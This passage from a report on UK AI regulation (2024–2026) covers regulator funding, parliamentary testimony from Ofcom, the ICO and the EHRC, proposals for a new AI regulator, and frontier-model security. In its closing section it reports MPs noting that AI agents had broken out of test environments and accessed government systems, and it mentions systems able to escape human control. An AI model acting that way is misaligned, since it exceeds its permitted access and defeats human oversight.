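Labour won the election in July 2024 and kept the sectoral approach, but planned a law for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. On 21 November peers debated the Lords report on large language models (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). Baroness Stowell, who had chaired the inquiry, said that relying on existing regulators would work only if they were "properly resourced and empowered". She also asked for an update on the central team.

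Lord Vallance, by then a science minister, replied for the government. The white paper had cited a warning about rushed rules that he gave as chief scientific adviser. He said that existing regulators would continue to deal with AI tools in their own sectors, and pointed to trials that the nuclear and medicines regulators had run with companies. He also said that a new Regulatory Innovation Office would help ensure that regulators had the necessary skills. He described a central function that monitored risks from AI, but announced no money for regulators and did not mention the £10 million.

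The government's formal reply to the MPs came out on 10 January 2025 as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). In *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, Whittaker reports that ministers said they were "committed to ensuring that regulators have the right expertise and resources" and would fund AI skills, but he gives no amount.

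Ministers do not appear to have taken up the levy. Whittaker, Wiggin's *Governance of AI* and SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) all summarise the reply, and none mentions it. Summaries can omit things, but lawyers who advise technology companies would be unlikely to overlook a new charge on their clients.

The three summaries do not mention any promise to publish the gap analysis either. Wiggin records that the government responded to the committee's concern about gaps by expressing confidence in existing regulators as "best placed" to apply rules in the fields they knew, and by pointing to the Regulatory Innovation Office. This did not answer the committee's question about legal powers. Without a published analysis, nobody outside government can see which failures come from missing powers and which from missing staff, so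 it is hard to judge how much of the problem money could solve.

Three days later ministers went a little further. They had asked the technology adviser Matt Clifford to write a plan for making more of AI, and he recommended that they commit to funding regulators' AI capabilities, some of which he thought needed urgent attention. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), its response to his 50 recommendations, marked this one "Agree". The government promised that each department would discuss future needs with the regulators it sponsors, and that the science department would assess the results with the Treasury's help before the 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets. In April Vallance told peers that regulators had been encouraged to bid for money to improve their AI capability, as Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records. This process could have produced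 the cost estimate that the MPs had lacked, but it left the funding decision until later.

Clifford's other recommendations on regulators were about growth. The government agreed to stress safe AI innovation in its guidance to regulators, and to ask those with significant AI work to report publicly on how they had promoted innovation. In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (January 2026), Kendall and Kyle asked 19 regulators for plans and annual reports on that subject. In February 2024 the government had instead asked regulators to describe the risks in their fields and say whether they had the skills to address them.

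### What became of the money

In a written answer, apparently from spring 2024, the government said it was still designing a way to allocate the £10 million. It expected to launch the fund "this summer" and to spend the money during 2024–25 and 2025–26, according to Parallel Parliament. The election followed, and no public document shows which regulators, if any, received money from the fund under that name, or whether the new government cancelled it.

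Money for regulators' AI skills appeared in September 2025, through the Regulatory Innovation Office. Labour had set up the office in October 2024 to make the UK the best place in the world to invest in and commercialise new technologies. It has no power to regulate companies, but it gives regulators grants and advice and looks for rules that hold up new products. In its first year it concentrated on space, drones, engineering biology and AI in healthcare. The office sees a lack of capacity and skills as a problem mainly because it delays innovation. The MPs had been at least as concerned that regulators would lack the resources to investigate. The two aims overlap, since engineers who can assess a product quickly may also notice what is wrong with it, but a fund designed to speed up approvals will not necessarily pay for investigations.

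The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* announced £2.7 million for regulators' AI capability on 3 September 2025. By October the Regulatory Innovation Office put its "new" AI Capability Fund at up to £3.6 million, and listed these projects:

| Recipient | Project | Published award |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | Prototype online library of digital rules for businesses | £800,000 |
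| Office for Nuclear Regulation | Supervised trials of AI in nuclear installations | £261,028 |
| ICO | Groundwork for real-world tests of AI data protection technology | Not stated |
| Ofgem (energy) | AI tool to speed up funding for infrastructure | Not stated |
| Civil Aviation Authority | AI analysis of accident reports, and AI assistants to help with drone approvals | Not stated |
| Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit | Research on rules for off-road self-driving vehicles | Not stated |

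The DRCF (2025) and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *ONR awarded quarter of a million pounds to develop AI capability* (2025) report how much each body received. The nuclear regulator won its grant in a competition, for a project due to end in March 2026. It planned to study uses such as reading X-ray images of welds and sorting radioactive waste, which should teach its staff something about the AI that nuclear companies want to introduce. The Ofgem and aviation projects instead help regulators use AI in their own work, whereas the white paper's plan depends on their ability to govern other people's AI. None of the listed projects is for auditing AI systems already in use, and the EHRC is not among the recipients.

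The new fund may have replaced the £10 million one. If so, its budget was a little over a third of that amount, and its awards came 19 months after the first fund was announced. If the two were separate, there is no public record of spending from the first.

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published that January, listed the £3.6 million as additional funding for regulators, along with £8.9 million from the Regulators' Pioneer Fund. The £8.9 million was not mainly for governing AI. The fund also supports local councils, and its latest projects include drone deliveries in rural Scotland and guidance for landlords on sensors in social housing. The report also put the 2025 Spending Review's funding for the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, at £240 million.

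## Regulators' own testimony and the call for a new AI regulator, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six MPs and six peers, opened an inquiry into whether existing law and regulation protected people's rights against AI. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the first public hearing, on 29 October, that the UK regulated AI "only incidentally and not well" (transcript, Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). He said that few rules covered the development, sale or purchase of AI outside safety fields such as medicine. Recruitment and large parts of the public sector had no regulator, he added, and existing regulators lacked money and powers. Much of this repeated the institute's 2023 report.

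Birtwistle also thought ministers had become keener to deregulate. They had asked regulators how they would support economic growth and promised to cut the cost of regulation to business by 25%. A former Amazon executive now chaired the CMA, and the AI Security Institute had dropped algorithmic bias from its stated agenda. Birtwistle's own institute has long argued for stronger regulation, so he was not a neutral witness. But if he was right about the pressure on regulators, extra staff might not lead to more enforcement.

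### Three regulators give evidence

On 4 February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC together. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked what would make AI easier to regulate: more resources, more expertise, more powers or clearer guidance. Their answers appear in the committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026).

Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said the biggest difficulty was the pace of change, which he called "a challenge that we are resourced to meet". Ofcom had around 100 technology experts and around 60 experts in AI and machine learning, though he did not say whether the 60 were part of the 100. Ofcom had told peers two years earlier that it had 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts, so its AI team may have grown little, although the two categories are not identical. Breeze sounded more comfortable than Ofcom's chief executive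 had in 2024, when she warned MPs about its spending cap.

Breeze described mostly legal limits, which Ofcom could not remove by hiring more engineers. The Online Safety Act covers particular types of service and particular harms, and some AI chatbots and image generators do not fit neatly into either list. Parliament chose not to cover false content that is legal, except where it harms children. Ofcom has no powers over the companies that develop the underlying models, so it values the AI Security Institute's work on those models.

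William Malcolm of the ICO said the regulator could always do more with more money, "but we work within the envelope we have". It therefore concentrated on the cases where it could have the most effect. He thought the ICO had the powers it needed wherever AI processed personal data, but accepted that some questions about foundation models were still open.

The ICO was also about to gain powers under the Data (Use and Access) Act to compel witnesses and to require a company to pay for a technical report by a third party. The power to require reports could partly make up for a shortage of staff, because the ICO could examine more AI systems without employing every engineer who did the work. It would still need people who could ask for the right tests and recognise a poor report.

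Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, gave a very different account. She agreed about the pace of change but called capacity and resources one of her organisation's biggest problems. In 2012 the government had set the EHRC's budget at £17.1 million, which was then the minimum it needed to perform its legal duties. The budget had been frozen since, while the EHRC had taken on extra work such as gender pay gap reporting. She expected a small increase in the coming financial year.

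Stephenson described the freeze as "a 35% cut over the last 10 years", but it began in 2012 and so had lasted nearly 14. The percentage may also be a little high. UK consumer prices rose by roughly 45% between 2012 and early 2026, which would reduce the value of a frozen budget by about 31%, though other measures of inflation give higher figures. To buy what £17.1 million bought in 2012, the EHRC would need about £7.7 million more each year. The £10 million fund of 2024 had offered all the regulators together about £5 million a year.

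The headline of Computer Weekly's report on the hearing, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, fits Stephenson's evidence much better than that of the other two witnesses. Breeze said Ofcom had the resources, and Malcolm did not ask for more.

### What the EHRC left undone

The EHRC had warned ministers about this in 2023, when it responded to the white paper. Its chair at the time, Baroness Falkner, said that it needed to expand to meet the challenge of AI. "We cannot do that without government funding," she said, according to DIGIT, a technology news site.

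In 2024 the EHRC said it would take the five principles into account in the enforcement and advisory work it had already planned, but that anything more would require "a significant reallocation of our resources", according to Local Government Lawyer, a legal news site. It therefore had no plans to write dedicated guidance during the rest of its strategic plan. This undermined the white paper's proposal to address biased recruitment software through joint guidance from bodies such as the EHRC.

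In 2025, ministers promised that departments would discuss future needs with their regulators before the Spending Review. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that this "did not happen for us". This is only one regulator's account, but her regulator had complained about money more consistently than any other.

She said that with more resources the EHRC would, for example, examine the use of AI in criminal justice and social security, where oversight is weaker, and help other regulators understand equality law. She said that when HM Revenue and Customs used AI to look for people who had left the country but still claimed child benefit, 63% of those it identified had not left permanently. Some had flown out and come home overland through Ireland, so the data did not record their return.

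The EHRC had also backed an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, failed to recognise him. Stephenson said the driver could not have afforded the case without the EHRC's support. Such cases are expensive, so the EHRC's budget partly determines how many people in his position can reach a court.

She said the EHRC's difficulty was "less about powers" than capacity, and Anna Boaden had told peers much the same in 2023. The EHRC can already demand evidence and examine the data behind a system that may discriminate. Of the three regulators, it is the clearest case of one that more money would help.

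### The argument over a single regulator

Many of those who sent evidence to the committee wanted a specialist AI regulator. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, put the case to the three witnesses by comparing AI with medicines. She argued that the pharmaceutical industry is large, creates jobs and does enormous good, but can also do great damage. No developed country would manage without a medicines regulator, she said, even though other bodies handle the privacy and human rights questions that medicines raise.

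Her comparison answers a common objection that a new regulator would overlap with existing ones. The medicines regulator overlaps with the ICO whenever a medical device processes patients' records, and nobody thinks that makes either redundant. Chakrabarti also asked whether any of the three could approve or refuse a new AI product before its release. Stephenson said the EHRC could not. Malcolm said that organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but that the ICO had no veto.

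Breeze replied that the answer depended on the kind of technology AI was. If it resembled electricity, a general-purpose technology, the country would normally leave each regulator to deal with its effects in their own sector. If it was closer to pharmaceuticals, it might need something more specific. He did not reject a new body, but said that Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Stephenson pointed out that AI was "not one thing", because the term covers both facial recognition cameras and chatbots. She wanted ministers to fund existing regulators properly first, including for joint work, and then deal with any remaining gaps.

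Both called it a live debate, a softer position than the Alan Turing Institute heard in 2022, when regulators unanimously opposed a single AI regulator. Both still had an interest in the outcome, since a new body could take over part of their work or compete with them for money.

The medicines comparison is most persuasive for a product with a definite purpose. A regulator could require the developer of a recruitment tool to test it for bias before selling it, much as a drug company must run trials. A general-purpose model is harder to approve this way because its developer cannot know everything that customers will build with it. A regulator would have to judge the model's general abilities and leave someone else to judge each use.

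A new regulator would also need specialists, most obviously from technology companies and existing regulators. Hiring the ICO's best engineers would hardly increase regulators' total capacity. But a single team could serve many small regulators. The Alan Turing Institute's proposed hub would have done this without giving anyone new powers.

Coordination is another argument for a central body. Breeze thought that four members was "about right" for the DRCF, partly because a larger group would be harder to coordinate. That may suit the four members, but it leaves the equality regulator, the EHRC, outside the main forum for dealing with AI. The EHRC has worked with the DRCF on a project about fairness in AI but is still not a member.

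Some politicians who supported the original plan also opposed a single regulator. Lord Harper, a member of the Conservative government that wrote the white paper, told peers on 4 June 2026 that existing regulators should apply the principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### The Joint Committee's conclusions

The Joint Committee on Human Rights sided with Chakrabarti, one of its members. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee described the existing law as "patchy and confused" and objected that no single body coordinated the many regulators with some responsibility for AI. It also thought developers could too easily pass liability to the organisations that used their systems but often knew less about the risks.

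Under the committee's plan, low-risk systems would face light requirements and high-risk ones would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Developers, suppliers and users would have to check for risks to human rights. The law would ban some uses. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the ban would extend to very powerful systems that risked widespread and very serious harm, including those able to escape effective human control.

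The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a new independent regulator with a basis in law. It would monitor harm, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish wrongdoing. It would also be the central point of contact for people with concerns about AI, so a rejected job applicant, for example, would no longer have to work out which of several regulators to approach.

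The committee listed regulators' funding and technical expertise among the problems with existing protections, but left both out of its summary. The summary focuses on gaps in the law, weak coordination and developers' freedom to avoid responsibility. The committee therefore put more weight on the design of the system than Stephenson had.

The committee's own plan would still need a lot of capacity. A regulator that investigates complaints can choose the most serious ones, as the ICO does, but one that must approve every high-risk system before release delays a product whenever it sets an application aside. If it had too few staff, companies would have to wait, or officials would approve systems after a superficial check. Neither the committee's summary nor its announcement gives a cost for the new regulator or explains who would pay.

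The government had two months to reply, until 14 November. On 17 November, campaigners wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer, to complain that no reply had appeared. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) reproduced the complaint on 1 December and reported no reply since. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records that the deadline passed with no commitments. In September, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had written to the chair of another committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026), which neither promised nor ruled out a new regulator.

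### Finance as a test of whether money is enough

The financial regulators have far more money than the EHRC, and can use it to hire specialists. The FCA can raise its own fees, and both it and the Bank of England had told peers that they employed dozens of data scientists.

After an inquiry that began in February 2025, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in a January 2026 report that financial regulators were not "doing enough" about the risks of AI, according to *AI in financial services*, a briefing by the law firm HFW. The MPs thought that a "wait-and-see approach" exposed the public and the financial system to harm. They criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the government, as Borden Ladner Gervais' *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators’ Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

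The Treasury Committee was criticising the regulators' choice to wait, though waiting can be reasonable, as ministers had argued in 2023 when they opposed early legislation. A larger budget would give regulators the means to investigate AI, but their leaders would still have to decide that investigating is worth the trouble, and they may hesitate if ministers are also pressing them to support growth.

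This does not weaken the EHRC's case for more money. The FCA could afford to do more about AI if it chose to, whereas the EHRC had warned ministers which work it would have to leave undone.

### The most advanced models

A third parliamentary committee examined AI security risks, which the white paper had largely set aside. On 13 October 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by the AI Security Institute and government officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). On 18 November the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the first report from its long-term inquiry into AI.

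The report is mainly about "frontier" models, the most capable ones available. Overseeing them is a different job from overseeing AI in a particular industry. When the EHRC examines a recruitment tool, it can check whether the tool treated one group of applicants worse than another. The EHRC needs people who understand both statistics and equality law for this, and it can usually act after employers have started using the tool, because the recruiter can withdraw it.

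A frontier model has no single use, so its overseer has to find out what a criminal could do with it and what it might do without anyone's permission. This requires researchers who can test for dangerous abilities before release, sometimes while the developer is using the model only internally. The MPs noted that AI agents had already broken out of test environments and gained access to government systems. Acting after release may be too late, particularly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside the UK's jurisdiction.

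The UK already has a body with much of the necessary expertise, the AI Security Institute. The committee praised it as an internationally recognised centre for testing models, but stressed that it "is not a regulator". Companies cooperate with it voluntarily, so they do not have to show it a model before release or tell it about an incident, and they can release a model even if its assessment is worse than their own.

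The MPs identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Most concern missing legal powers or duties, such as a right of access to models, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop a release. None is a shortage of money or staff. The AI Security Institute has almost the opposite problem from the EHRC, because it is well funded but cannot compel a developer to do anything.

The committee warned, however, that the institute's work depended on access to talent, which the government needed to protect and strengthen. It said the UK would have to "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its expertise because the technology changes so quickly. Much of what a frontier tester knows may be out of date within a year or two, whereas a regulator of recruitment software could train its staff in equality law and expect most of that knowledge to last.

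The report's summary does not name a regulator to hold the missing powers. It says that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable, and it calls for a strategy to explain how existing and new laws would fit together. Giving the powers to the AI Security Institute would be the quickest way to combine them with expertise. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues against this, saying that the AI Security Institute should be an independent technical body and not a regulator. Developers may speak more openly to scientists who cannot fine them. But if the powers went to a separate regulator, it would have to either rely on the AI Security Institute's tests or build a second team from the same small pool of researchers.

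On 30 November Burnham set out four principles for AI before a committee of MPs. He wanted people to be able to control AI systems, developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts to check developers' safety work, and everyone involved to aim for the greatest benefit from AI while limiting its risks. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that the independent checks might involve placing experts inside the companies. Burnham presented the principles as the start of an international discussion before the UK takes over the G20 presidency. They cover several of the gaps the MPs had identified, but not the staffing of existing regulators or the creation of a new one.
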